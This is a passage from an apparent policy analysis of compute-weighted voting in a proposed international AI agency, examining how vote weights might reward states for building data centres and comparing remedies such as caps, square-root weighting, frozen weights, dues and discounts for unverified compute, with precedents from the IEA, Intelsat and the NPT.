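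This makes the power to pass decisions alone more worrying than the power to block them. With a veto, A could keep limits weak, and other members may have to accept that for A to join. With two-thirds of the votes, it could also write limits that fall mainly on B. The participation argument doesn't require giving A that power, because B can also refuse to join. B is the rival A would most want in the agreement, but under a strictly weighted two-thirds rule, B's votes would never change a decision.

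## Are votes worth enough to change what states build?

State A would control the agency's limits even if it had never thought about votes when it built its data centres. But the objection that votes reward building matters only if somebody builds more to get votes. A sceptic would say that nobody will, because companies build data centres for profit, governments encourage them for security and prestige, and a few percentage points of the votes in an international agency add very little to those reasons.

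The amounts of money support the sceptic. Goldman Sachs expects Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and China's major firms about $102 billion (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Four of the American companies spent $208.7 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier, according to the blog post *Is Compute the New Oil?* A June projection in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the five companies' capital spending overtaking the cash from their operations by that quarter. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains that the companies are betting the new hardware will run AI agents that do work people do today. Technology executives also argue that whoever has the most computing power will take the biggest share of the profit (Satariano, Mozur and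 colleagues, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*).

The security motive for building doesn't depend on votes either. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how chips, electricity, water and skilled workers contribute to national power. Its model has no agency or voting rule, but an arms race can start in it once governments focus on how their AI power compares with a rival's. The model is a diagram of assumed causes that Clancy and Naugle haven't yet turned into a simulation. Governments talk in similar terms, though. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They all belong to an American-led initiative that aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", or reliance on suppliers that could use it to apply pressure, as the American broadcaster VOA reports.

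### The price of a percentage point

To estimate how much votes could add to these motives, we need the cost of a data centre and the size of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, the computing power of 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion. That comes to about $32 billion per gigawatt, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent.

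Customers had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its figures imply about 12 million by the middle of that year. The total then grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch's data in a Russian report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Together these figures give about 31 million by mid-2026, though some of those chips were still waiting for installation. (The much smaller totals from Abecassis and colleagues come from a dataset of AI supercomputers that covers only part of the world's chips.)

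At $50,000 per H100 equivalent, replacing the whole stock would cost about $1.55 trillion. Power use gives a rough check on this method. AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, according to the Stanford AI Index figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. At $32 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $950 billion, close to the $1 trillion for 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The price could be much lower. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, put the total cost of owning an H100 equivalent at $20,000 in 2026, which would reduce the cost of the stock to $620 billion.

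A state with no compute would need about 313,000 H100 equivalents to gain 1% of the votes. They would cost about $16 billion and need half a gigawatt of power. A state with 15% of the votes would pay about $18 billion for its next percentage point, and a state with 75% would pay $65 billion, because the compute a state adds also raises the total, which dilutes the share it already has. At AI 2027's lower cost, a point would cost the state with no compute about $6 billion and the state with 75% of the votes $26 billion.

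Buying enough votes to change who controls the agency would cost far more. In the five-state example, the other four states would have to add compute equal to 12.5% of the existing stock to take away A's two-thirds majority. That would cost $194 billion even if A built nothing in the meantime. This is nearly twice what Goldman Sachs expects China's major firms to invest in 2026. In the same projection, American companies spend more than seven times as much as Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so at these rates the American lead is more likely to grow than shrink.

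Vote share also shrinks quickly when everyone else is building. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a state that gains 1% of the votes and then stops building has 0.38% after one year and 0.15% after two. With annual recounts, a data centre that initially earns one percentage point provides the equivalent of that point for 1.6 years over its five-year life, about a third of what it would provide if the world's stock stayed constant.

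These prices also depend on how compute is measured. The 2.6-fold growth is in peak 8-bit operations, which Epoch also uses to calculate H100 equivalents. Capacity grew 4.6-fold by Epoch's measure of how many AI agents the chips could serve at once. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of that capacity but only half of the peak operations. A rule that counted capacity for agents would therefore give more votes for new Nvidia chips and fewer for the older ones that states already have.

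### What Security Council votes have been worth

There is no market for votes in an AI agency, but economists have estimated what the United States pays for influence over votes on the UN Security Council. The Council has fifteen members with one vote each. Five are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms and can't re-elect them immediately.

Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used data on aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They compared each country's aid in its years on the Council with its aid in other years, so a country that always received generous aid and often won a seat wouldn't distort the result. They also allowed for changes that affected all countries at once.

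American aid to a country rose by 59% while it served on the UN Security Council, or about $16 million a year for a typical developing country. Aid from the UN rose by 8%, or about $1 million. The extra American aid was about $45 million in years when the Council dealt with important events, which Kuziemko and Werker identified from *New York Times* coverage of the Council. Aid rose around the time a country won its seat and fell back soon after it left, so a lasting friendship with Washington does not easily explain the increase.

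These sums are small compared with the cost of chips. At $45 million a year for each of the fifteen votes, all the votes for five years would be worth about $3.4 billion, or perhaps $7 billion adjusted for inflation. One per cent of $7 billion is $70 million, less than half a per cent of the $16 billion that a newcomer would pay for one percentage point of the vote in the AI agency.

The study may understate what votes would be worth in an agency that licenses training runs. The United States can already veto any Council resolution it dislikes, so it needs other countries' votes only to pass the ones it wants. The aid it paid could also be much less than the votes were worth to it, because a poor country with little at stake in a distant crisis may sell its vote cheaply. And a Council resolution seldom decides whether a company may use hardware that cost it tens of billions of dollars, as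 a vote in the licensing agency might.

A licensing decision could do that. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the agency refuses to let OpenAI train its next model for six months. About $25 billion of compute would have to serve older models or do other permitted work. If that compute earned a fifth less, the refusal would cost OpenAI $5 billion, about seventy times the inflation-adjusted value of 1% of the Council's votes for five years. Rival companies would gain some of what OpenAI lost, so their governments would care about the decision too.

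The Security Council can authorise wars, a power no AI agency is likely to have. If governments pay only tens of millions of dollars for influence there, it would be a mistake to assume they would pay billions for influence in an AI agency just because companies have more money at stake.

### How large the subsidy could be

The table applies the subsidy formula, V(1 − v)/(pC), to the $1.55 trillion stock and three guesses at V, the worth of all the votes over five years. The lowest, $10 billion, is a little above the estimate from the Security Council. The middle value, $100 billion, would be reasonable if the agency made several decisions a year like the one about OpenAI. The highest, $1 trillion, would be reasonable if a government expected the agency to decide who gets militarily decisive AI first.

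| Value of all the votes for five years | Value of one percentage point | Repaid to a state with 2% of the votes, constant stock | Repaid to the same state, stock growing 2.6-fold a year | Repaid to a state with 75%, stock growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 6.3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 63% | 20% | 5% |

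(With AI 2027's $20,000 per H100 equivalent, the percentages repaid would be two and a half times as large.)

For the low and middle values, the sceptic is mostly right. If each 1% of subsidy led to 1% more compute, as in the earlier example, and the five states' combined stock kept growing at its present rate, the middle value would add about 0.9% to that stock, or about three days' growth. Even the highest value would add only 8.5%, or a month's growth. Nobody knows how strongly builders would respond, but their response would have to be many times stronger than assumed here to matter much for the world total.

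In the short run, votes might add even less to the world's compute, because chipmakers can't keep up with demand. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips they can make, according to Li and Bye. Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving an H100 for an hour from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026, according to *Is Compute the New Oil?* A government that bought chips for votes would therefore partly be outbidding other customers, and its purchases would add little to the total until chipmakers expanded.

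The result is less reassuring for a strong agency. If the agency only publishes technical standards, its votes may be worth less than even $10 billion. If it licenses every large training run, and governments expect those licences to determine who leads in AI, a value of $1 trillion may not be absurd. The voting rule would therefore give states little reason to build more compute when the agency is too weak to restrain them, and the most reason when it has real power over training. The exception, as before, is a state that has reached a binding cap on its chips.

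Slower growth would also increase the reward. If the agency's limits on training made companies less eager to build, and the world's stock of compute stopped growing, a state's votes would no longer be diluted over time. At the middle value, the subsidy to a state with 2% of the votes would then rise from 2% to 6.3%. Data centres would become less profitable at the same time, so more of them would be close enough to breaking even for a small subsidy to matter.

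### Which governments might respond

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their government would gain few votes by pushing them to build more. Compute-weighted voting is more likely to influence governments that already pay for national compute or compete to host foreign data centres. These governments already have the budgets and officials, and their projects often need public money because the projects don't earn back their costs.

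The European Union has one of the largest such programmes, with five "gigafactories" planned by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's commitments to these and other public computing projects at over €20 billion. They want the EU to pool its capacity with that of other mid-sized economies to protect their sovereignty, reduce their dependence on American and Chinese models, and gain "more weight in shaping global AI governance". That last aim is close to wanting votes, but it comes from a proposal by researchers, and the EU might have chosen to build the gigafactories without it.

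Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts Google's TPU v7 at 2.3 times the power of an H100. If each gigafactory chip were that powerful, the five sites would hold about 1.4% of the world's compute in mid-2027 at the present rate of growth. At the middle value of V, the votes for that compute would be worth about $450 million over five years. That is about 2% of the public commitments, so the votes couldn't justify the programme, though they might help its supporters defend it or win approval for a sixth site.

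Britain, too, has cited influence over rules as one of its motives. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, called for national champions in AI, partly so that Britain would have a say in how AI is governed. The government later promised up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030. Even if it spent all of that on data centres at $50,000 per H100 equivalent, it would buy less than 0.2% of the mid-2026 stock. Under the plan, influence would come from having important companies, and a vote formula based on compute would reward that only indirectly.

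South Korea has a more competitive goal, which is to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Its government budgeted about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Most of its stated reasons are economic, and the budget covers much more than compute. But a government that cares about its rank in AI might also care about its place on a published list of vote shares, even if the extra votes never changed a decision. The subsidy formula leaves out prestige, so it could underestimate how strongly such governments would respond.

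If the agency counts compute by location, governments that compete to host data centres could gain votes much more cheaply than those that build their own. A company might spend $32 billion on a one-gigawatt site and bring a small host country about two percentage points of the votes. At the middle value of V, with the stock still growing, those votes would be worth about $650 million to the host. Gaining votes worth a few hundred million dollars per site could lead governments to make offers like India's tax holiday more generous, or help one country outbid another. This would mostly change where companies build, since many of the sites would exist anyway.

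### Building up before the talks

Governments might also build up compute because they expect to negotiate a treaty. A state with many data centres can demand a higher cap, a permanent seat or an exemption, and its threat to stay out is more serious. Governments would have this incentive even if votes did not depend on compute. Existing strength shaped both the American share in Forethought's project and the naval limits of 1922. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that mid-sized economies would hold "valuable cards" in future negotiations if they had competitive models of their own.

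Compute-weighted voting is responsible only for the part of this build-up that would not happen if governments expected another system, such as one vote per state. If a government would add ten data centres to strengthen its bargaining position under either system, and an eleventh only to gain votes, replacing the formula would prevent only the eleventh.

The two motives should lead governments to build somewhat differently. A government preparing to bargain wants compute it could use if the talks failed, so it needs modern chips, reliable power and control over the sites. A government seeking votes needs only compute that the agency will include on the counting date, which could mean leased or obsolete chips. Bargaining should also become less important once the treaty is signed, although some governments would keep building in case they had to renegotiate. If votes were recalculated every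 year, they would keep rewarding new compute.

The rule itself probably has the largest effect on small states. In treaty talks, the major powers can ignore a country with 0.5% of the world's compute, and another half-gigawatt data centre wouldn't change that. Under a compute formula, the same data centre would triple the country's votes without anyone's agreement. The rule matters less to the United States, whose compute would win it a large say under almost any rule it was willing to accept.

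Today's build-up can't be a response to a compute-weighted voting formula, since no published design for an AI agency includes one. According to VOA, American and Chinese officials were still working out in November 2026 how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, and their mechanism for reporting emergencies wasn't yet operating. Better evidence would come from what governments did after a compute formula appeared in a draft treaty. If countries with few chips suddenly started buying or leasing them, and timed their purchases for the counting date, the votes would be the most likely explanation.

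## Would capping, flattening or freezing the weights remove the reward?

An agency that weights votes by compute could cap each state's votes, give large stocks less weight per chip, or stop recounting. Each option changes the reward for adding another chip, and some raise it for the states with the least compute.

In the five-state example, states A, B, C, D and E hold 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2 units of compute. Votes worth $100 billion over five years repay E 4.9% of the cost of a new unit and repay A 1.25%.

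### Capping the largest share

Suppose no state may hold more than 25% of the votes, and the agency shares any excess among the others in proportion to their compute. A gives up 50 points. B's share of those would lift it to 45%, so B is capped at 25% too, and its excess goes to C, D and E. Those three then hold half the votes, although they have only 10 units between them. C gets 25%, D 15% and E 10%.

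A and B gain nothing by building more, and neither does C, which is exactly at the cap. But if E adds one unit, it has 3 of the 11 units that share half the votes, and its share rises from 10% to 13.6%, a gain of 3.6 points compared with 0.97 without a cap. For small additions, the votes repay E about 20% of the cost, four times as much as without the cap, and repay D 17.5%. E's new unit also lowers C's share to 22.7%, and C has to build a unit of its own to get back to 25%. So the cap removes the reward for the two largest holders but makes competition among the other three much fiercer.

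The difference could matter to a government trying to attract a foreign data centre. A one-gigawatt site would give a host with no other compute about two points under the proportional rule and about eight with the cap. Those eight points would be worth nearly $3 billion over five years, even if the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on how the agency shares out the excess. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, based votes on members' use of its system. Under Article IX of its agreement, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the five states used this rule with a 25% cap, C would have 18.3% of the votes, D 16.3% and E 15.3%. Another unit would then add only 0.67 points to E's share, less than with no cap, because most of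 E's votes come from A's excess and E receives them whether or not it builds. The subsidy to E would fall to 3.4%.

Equal sharing has a different weakness in that it gives votes to states with no compute. A sixth state that joined with no chips would get 10% of the votes. A and B could no longer gain votes by building compute, but they could gain allies by bringing in friendly members.

Cancelling the excess does much less. If the agency counts A's compute only up to 25% of the world total, A casts 25 of the remaining 50 votes, or half. A also still has a reason to build, because each unit it adds raises the total and therefore the limit. Its marginal reward is 0.25 points per unit, the same as without the cap, while E's nearly doubles.

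A cap that shares out the excess does have an advantage if the agency wants states to cut back. Under the proportional rule, A loses more than eight percentage points by retiring 25 units. With the 25% cap and proportional sharing, it could retire 70 of its 75 units and still hold 25% of the vote.

A might refuse to join on those terms, since B, C, D and E could together pass a two-thirds decision against it. With a 40% cap, the others would have only 60%, so A could still block such a decision but could no longer pass one alone. The United States accepted something similar at Intelsat. According to Forethought, the interim agreements of 1964 guaranteed it at least 50.5% of the votes, and the permanent ones, from 1973, held it to 40% however much it used the satellites. The permanent agreements also let all but three of the governors pass a substantive decision however many votes they held,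 so the others could get around an American veto. But Intelsat wanted its members to use the satellites, so its cap is better evidence of what a powerful state will accept than of whether caps discourage building.

### Taking square roots

Instead of setting a hard limit, the agency could weight each state by the square root of its compute. The five states' shares would then be 48.3%, 21.6%, 12.5%, 9.7% and 7.9%. One more unit of compute would raise A's share by 0.17 percentage points, down from 0.25, but would raise E's by 1.6.

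If a state's weight is its compute raised to some power k, its marginal reward is

k × v(1 − v)/c

where v is its vote share and c its own compute. (With k = 1 and v = c/C, this is the earlier formula.) Square roots set k at 0.5, which on its own would halve the reward. But a small holder's vote share is now large for its compute, and for E that more than makes up for the halving.

The IMF's quota formula flattens shares in the same way, with an exponent of 0.95. That exponent would lower A's share only from 75% to 72.9%. An exponent of 0.8 would lower it to just below two-thirds.

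The table compares the subsidies under these rules. As before, the last column assumes that each 1% of subsidy leads a state to hold 1% more compute, and it leaves out how the states then respond to one another.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Extra compute (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.25% | 4.25% | 4.75% | 4.85% | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| 25% cap, excess shared by compute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5% | 20% | 0.9 |
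| 25% cap, excess shared equally | 0 | 0 | 3.25% | 3.35% | 3.4% | 0.3 |
| 25% cap, excess cancelled | 1.25% | 6.25% | 8.75% | 9.25% | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| Square roots | 0.8% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 9.1% | 1.7 |

Square-root weighting reduces the extra compute only slightly and moves some of it from A and B to the smaller states. The cap with proportional sharing cuts the total by more than half but puts all the remaining extra compute in D and E.

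The effect of square roots is most extreme for a state that starts with nothing. With square roots and the same five members, a newcomer needs only about 10,000 H100 equivalents for its first 1% of the votes. They would cost roughly $500 million, compared with $16 billion under the proportional rule. If all the votes are worth $100 billion over five years, that 1% is worth $1 billion, twice what the chips cost. Even if the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the votes would repay nearly the whole price. (An agency with many small members would have more square roots to add up, so the price would be higher, but still far below $16 billion.)

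Whether this matters depends on what the agency restrains. If it is concerned only with training runs that need tens of millions of chips, 10,000 chips in one more country are harmless, and spreading compute more widely might be welcome as a check on A. Under the MIRI researchers' treaty, they would be a problem, because 10,000 H100s could carry out a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. An agency with a limit that low wants few such clusters and few governments in control of them, but square-root weighting would reward states for creating more.

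If the agency counts compute by location, flattening and capping also give the leader a reason to move some of its own compute to other states. Under the 25% cap with proportional sharing, an extra unit in A adds nothing to A's share, but if A's companies moved two units to E, E's share would rise from 10% to 16.7% while A kept its 25%. A could do this with any small state that votes with it. Under square roots, moving ten units from A to E would raise their combined share from 56.2% to 59.5%. The same move would not change their combined share under the proportional rule.

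### Freezing the weights

Freezing the weights at a past year's levels removes the reward for every state, large or small, and lets a state retire chips without losing votes, but it cannot keep the weights accurate.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) shows how long a freeze can last. Western governments founded it in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, to coordinate their response to shortages. It is one of the closest parallels to an agency that weights votes by the activity it restrains, because members must be ready to cut their oil consumption by 7% or 10% in an emergency, and most of their votes were based on that consumption. According to the IEA's own history, the founders set the votes using figures for 1973, the latest available, and the agency still went back to those figures whenever a new member joined.

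The founders did not intend to freeze the weights permanently. The treaty, published with the amended weights by the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, requires the Governing Board to review the votes every year, but only a unanimous Board can change them. Redistribution raises one member's share only by lowering another's, so some member always has a reason to refuse. Colgan (2009), in *The International Energy Agency*, calculated that using figures for 2005 would give South Korea and Spain significantly more votes and take a large number from the United States, Britain and Canada. He reports that several attempts to update the votes failed in the 1990s. The agency's history, written around 1994, mentions none, so they may have come later.

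South Korea therefore has one vote for its oil consumption, while Germany, which now uses less oil, has seven. The mismatch has done little visible harm, because the Board almost always decides by consensus. It could matter more as the agency tries to admit large new consumers. Its members agreed to open talks on India's request for full membership (IEA, 2024), and ministers were still discussing it (IEA, 2026). India is one of the world's largest oil consumers, but on 1973 figures it would probably get only one or two consumption votes. Colgan expected China and India to ask for more than the East European countries that had joined earlier and accepted the existing arrangement.

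Compute weights would go out of date much faster than oil weights. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that states held in the base year will make up less than 1% of it five years later. If B grew from 15 units to 60 while the others stayed the same, it would hold 41% of the compute but still have 15% of the votes, and it would have little reason to remain a member.

If governments think there is a one-in-four chance of a recount, about a quarter of the reward returns. A unanimity rule like the IEA's makes a freeze more believable because it makes the weights almost impossible to change, even once they are out of date.

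### The nuclear cut-off

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) froze a status rather than votes, and latecomers' objections to it are better documented. According to Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias*, Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This definition covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and every other country could join only by promising not to have nuclear weapons. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could qualify by rushing a test.

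India considered this discriminatory and stayed out. Raina (2022) calls the cut-off India's major objection during the negotiations, which had begun in 1965. China qualified without taking part in the talks, because it had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after its border war with India. Kumar asks why India didn't test before 1967, and whether its leaders misjudged what the treaty would mean for them. If they did, a later government that expects a cut-off might try to avoid the same mistake.

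Some countries that eventually joined were unhappy too. In 1968, Italians resented the "second-class status" of countries without the bomb, according to American intelligence reports in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Italy still ratified the treaty in 1975, and almost every state has now joined.

The treaty's freeze removed official status as a reward for building nuclear weapons. India tested a device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, but Weiss, in *India and the NPT*, found that the treaty's members still did not treat India as a nuclear-weapon state. Changing the cut-off would take an amendment, which each of the five recognised powers could block. Yet nine states now have nuclear weapons, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), so four of them built arsenals without gaining recognition under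 the treaty. They wanted the weapons for other reasons, and a frozen voting formula would likewise leave the commercial and military motives for building compute in place.

The cut-off also did not limit the five. They could add warheads and still fit the definition, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. Other members could still prepare to build a bomb. Before the treaty was finished, a State Department analyst noticed that a country could lawfully come close to having one, withdraw, and complete it quickly.

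The cut-off does not explain all the treaty's later troubles. The 2026 review conference ended without agreement, like those of 2015 and 2022, but *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. Most latecomers have accepted their frozen status for decades. However, those that rejected it included countries that went on to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency would suffer most from losing the same kind of state, one that is small at the cut-off and growing quickly.

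Governments could also negotiate fixed weights without using a base year. Forethought notes that EU members negotiated their Council votes under the Treaty of Nice. Negotiating would avoid an argument over old chip counts, but states would still have a reason to build up compute before the talks.

### Averaging over several years

A rolling average, a possible compromise between freezing the weights and recounting them every year, would mostly change when states receive their votes. Suppose the agency uses each state's average compute over the last five annual counts. A unit that a state adds and keeps for five years counts for one-fifth in the first year, two-fifths in the second, and so on until it counts fully in the fifth. After the state retires it, it still counts for four more years, by one-fifth less each year. In total, the state gets the equivalent of five years at full weight,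 the same as under an annual recount.

The votes arrive two years later on average if the world's stock is constant, but only about seven months later if it grows 2.6-fold a year, and the total reward is again unchanged. A two-year delay might deter a government that cares little about what happens after the next election, but it should not deter one that plans data centres years ahead.

Averaging is more useful against chips that a state leases just for the counting date, provided the agency takes readings throughout the year. With monthly readings, a chip leased for one month counts as a twelfth of a chip in that year's figure. Averaging five annual snapshots wouldn't help, because the same lease would count as a fifth of a chip in each of five years instead of a whole chip in one.

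### Equal basic votes

Dividing some of the votes equally and the rest by compute also weakens the reward. If half the votes are equal, each of the five states starts with 10%. A ends up with 47.5% and E with 11%, and the subsidy halves for every state, to 0.6% for A and 2.45% for E. Unlike square roots, these basic votes don't increase any state's reward.

Basic votes at the IMF's level, about 5% of the total, would cut E's subsidy only from 4.9% to 4.7%. The IEA gives each country in its treaty's table three basic votes, which together make up 90 of the 190 votes. The United States has 42 of the 100 consumption votes but only 45 of the combined 190, or 24%. Most majority decisions need 60% of the combined votes and half of the basic votes, so the United States would need many partners even if it used far more oil.

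The founders gave each country three votes instead of setting aside a fixed percentage of the total to be split equally, so the equal part has grown from 40% in 1992 to 47% now as countries joined. An AI agency that copied this would weaken the reward for compute with every new member, but would also give existing members a reason to recruit friendly states.

A would resist splitting a large share of the votes equally among members. With five members, A loses its two-thirds majority once more than about 15% of the votes are split equally, and its simple majority once more than about 45% are. To persuade A to join, the agency might have to keep these basic votes so few that most of the reward for building remained.

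### Charging for compute

The agency could keep the voting rule and charge states for the compute that earns them votes. The break-even charge equals the value of the extra votes, V(1 − v)/C per unit. For E that is $980 million over five years, and for A $250 million. With today's stock of about 31 million H100 equivalents, the charge is about $630 a year per H100 equivalent for a state with 2% of the votes and $160 for one with 75%. No flat rate suits both, because one high enough to offset E's gain would charge A almost four times what its extra votes are worth.

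Dividing the agency's budget in proportion to compute solves this problem. When E or A adds a unit, its share of the bill rises by exactly as much as its share of the votes. If members pay a total of B over five years, the net reward becomes (V − B)(1 − v)/C, which is zero for every state when B equals V.

But B would have to be enormous. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international bodies and estimated that an AI organisation enforcing standards would need roughly $50 million to $500 million a year. The top of that range, $2.5 billion over five years, would lower E's subsidy only from 4.9% to 4.8%. Cancelling the reward would take $20 billion a year, twice the top of Curl's range for a joint research programme. If all the votes were worth only $10 billion, $2 billion a year would be enough.

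An agency could collect more than it spends and return the surplus, as long as the refunds didn't depend on compute. Equal refunds would preserve the incentive and help small members pay. But A holds three-quarters of the compute, so it would pay three-quarters of the bill and get back a fifth of the surplus. If the bill were $20 billion a year, A would lose roughly $11 billion of that, which is a lot to pay to join an agency that limits what it can do.

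Curl favours dues based on a member's stake in an organisation. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges by fleet tonnage, and the World Trade Organization by share of trade. But he also suggests capping contributions to discourage gaming. A cap would undo the offset, because a state that had reached it could gain more votes without paying more, and A would reach it first. He also suggests separating dues from votes, as the physics laboratory CERN does by giving each member one vote whatever it pays. That would remove the reward entirely, because it would give up compute-weighted voting.

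Votes encourage governments to exaggerate their compute and dues encourage them to hide it, so at the break-even charge they gain nothing by lying either way. In practice, no single charge could do this for every government. One that cared intensely about influence would still gain by building, while one that cared little would save money by hiding chips, which is worse for the agency. The agency would also have to suspend the votes of members that didn't pay, as the UN did with Lebanon in 2023, or a state could keep its votes without paying its dues.

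### What the agency would have to measure

Some remedies need much better data than others. Under a cap with proportional sharing, inspectors only have to establish that A is over the limit, but they need accurate figures for the smallest holders, because a hidden or invented cluster there would shift the most votes. Freezing the weights at a past base year requires only one count, but nobody can inspect data centres as they were then, so the agency would have to rely on sales records and company reports.

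| Remedy | Who still gains by building | Who loses influence, compared with an annual proportional count | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cap, excess shared by compute | D and E, far more than before; C once others push it below the cap | A | Exact totals for states below the cap |
| 25% cap, excess shared equally | C, D and E, less than before | A | Exact totals for all |
| 25% cap, excess cancelled | Everyone; A as much as before, the others more | A, though it keeps half the votes | Exact totals for all |
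| Square roots | Everyone; mostly small holders and newcomers | A | Exact totals, especially for small holders |
| Past base year | Nobody, unless they expect a recount | States that grow after the base year | One reliable count of a past year |
| Five-year average | Everyone, with a delay | Fast growers, for a few years | Regular readings over five years |
| Half the votes equal | Everyone, half as much | A | Exact totals and an agreed list of members |
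| Dues in proportion to compute | Everyone, unless dues match the value of the votes | States that can't pay | Exact totals and an estimate of what votes are worth |

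## Would discounting unsafeguarded compute or rewarding verified compliance work better?

The remedies discussed so far count compute equally whether or not it is inspected. An agency could instead give more votes for compute that its inspectors can check, so that a government seeking influence would have to let them in.

### Counting closed compute at a fifth

Suppose the agency counts safeguarded compute, which a state has declared and opened to verification, in full. Closed compute, which a state has declared but won't let inspectors check, counts at a fifth. A state with s units of safeguarded compute and u units of closed compute then has a weight of

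s + 0.2u

and its vote share is its weight divided by the total for all members.

In the five-state example, suppose A has opened 40% of its 75 units, B has opened 80% of its 15, and C, D and E have opened everything. A's weight is 30 + 0.2 × 45 = 39, and the total for all five states is 61.6. A then has 63.3% of the votes, B 20.5%, C 8.1%, D 4.9% and E 3.2%.

A has lost its two-thirds majority but could regain it by opening about eight of its 45 closed units. Opening all 45 would raise its share of the vote to 76.8%, a gain of 13.5 points. If all the votes are worth $100 billion over five years, that gain is worth $13.5 billion to A, or about $190 a year for each H100 equivalent it opens.

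The inspections should cost much less than that. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that a network of servers for checking chips' locations would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts, such as the location and amount of a state's compute, can reveal strategically sensitive information. A government might keep a military data centre closed to inspectors no matter how many votes it lost by doing so.

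Building compute still adds voting weight under the discount. Opening an old unit to inspection adds 0.8 to A's weight, while building a new safeguarded unit adds 1 and building a closed one adds 0.2. A government that wants votes would gain more from building an inspected data centre than from opening an existing one of the same size.

The discount also increases the reward for building safeguarded compute, because it shrinks the total that everyone's weight is measured against. A new safeguarded unit raises A's weight by 0.59 percentage points, instead of 0.25 under the plain proportional rule, and E's by 1.55, instead of 0.97. If each 1% of subsidy leads to 1% more compute, as before, and the states open everything new they build, they add about 4 units in total, compared with 2.1 under the plain rule.

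As A and B open their remaining sites, this extra reward disappears and A's share returns to 75%. If the discount worked perfectly, the agency would therefore end up with its original proportional rule, but with every declared chip open to inspection. That would be a success for an agency that restrains only hidden compute, but would leave one that restrains the total stock no better off.

The agency could give closed compute no votes. A would then gain no votes by building closed sites, but it would also have no reason to declare them. If closed compute instead counts at a fifth of its full weight, each closed unit that A declares earns it about 0.12 points, and the agency at least learns that the site exists.

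### Votes for compliance alone

The agency could ignore size and give each state one vote, multiplied by the fraction of its compute that inspectors can verify. A would have a weight of 0.4, B 0.8, and C, D and E 1 each. That gives A 9.5% of the votes, B 19% and the other three 23.8% each.

This rule ignores how much compute a state has, so a state with almost none can get the maximum number of votes. A sixth member whose only chips were in one inspected university cluster would have as many votes as C. With only the original five members, C, D and E could pass a two-thirds decision by themselves, so A would have even less reason to join than under one vote per state.

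Even this rule leaves a small reward for building. If A adds a safeguarded unit, its verified fraction rises from 30/75 to 31/76 and its share of the votes rises by 0.17 percentage points. Opening an existing unit to verification raises its share more, by 0.29 points, and once A has opened all its units, building more gains it nothing. Like the tropical timber votes that depended on forests, these votes would at least reward something the organisation wants.

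### Past size and present compliance

A combined rule would multiply each state's compute in a past year by its current compliance score. Suppose the score is the state's weight under the discount divided by all the compute it declares, so closed chips still count at a fifth of their compute. State A's score is 39/75 = 0.52. Its past compute is 75 units, so its weight is again 39. All five states start with the same shares as under the discount.

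The two rules give different results when A builds more compute. If A adds 25 closed units, its share rises from 63.3% to 66.1% under the plain discount. Under the combined rule, its score drops to 44/100 and its share falls to 59.4%.

Adding safeguarded units still raises A's score until all its compute is safeguarded. Each unit in a small new safeguarded site increases A's weight by 1 minus A's score. This gain is 0.48 at first and shrinks towards zero as A safeguards more of its compute. C, D and E already have perfect scores, so they gain nothing by building. The table shows the change in A's share, in percentage points, when A takes each action with a single unit.

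| What A does | Proportional rule | Discount | Compliance alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
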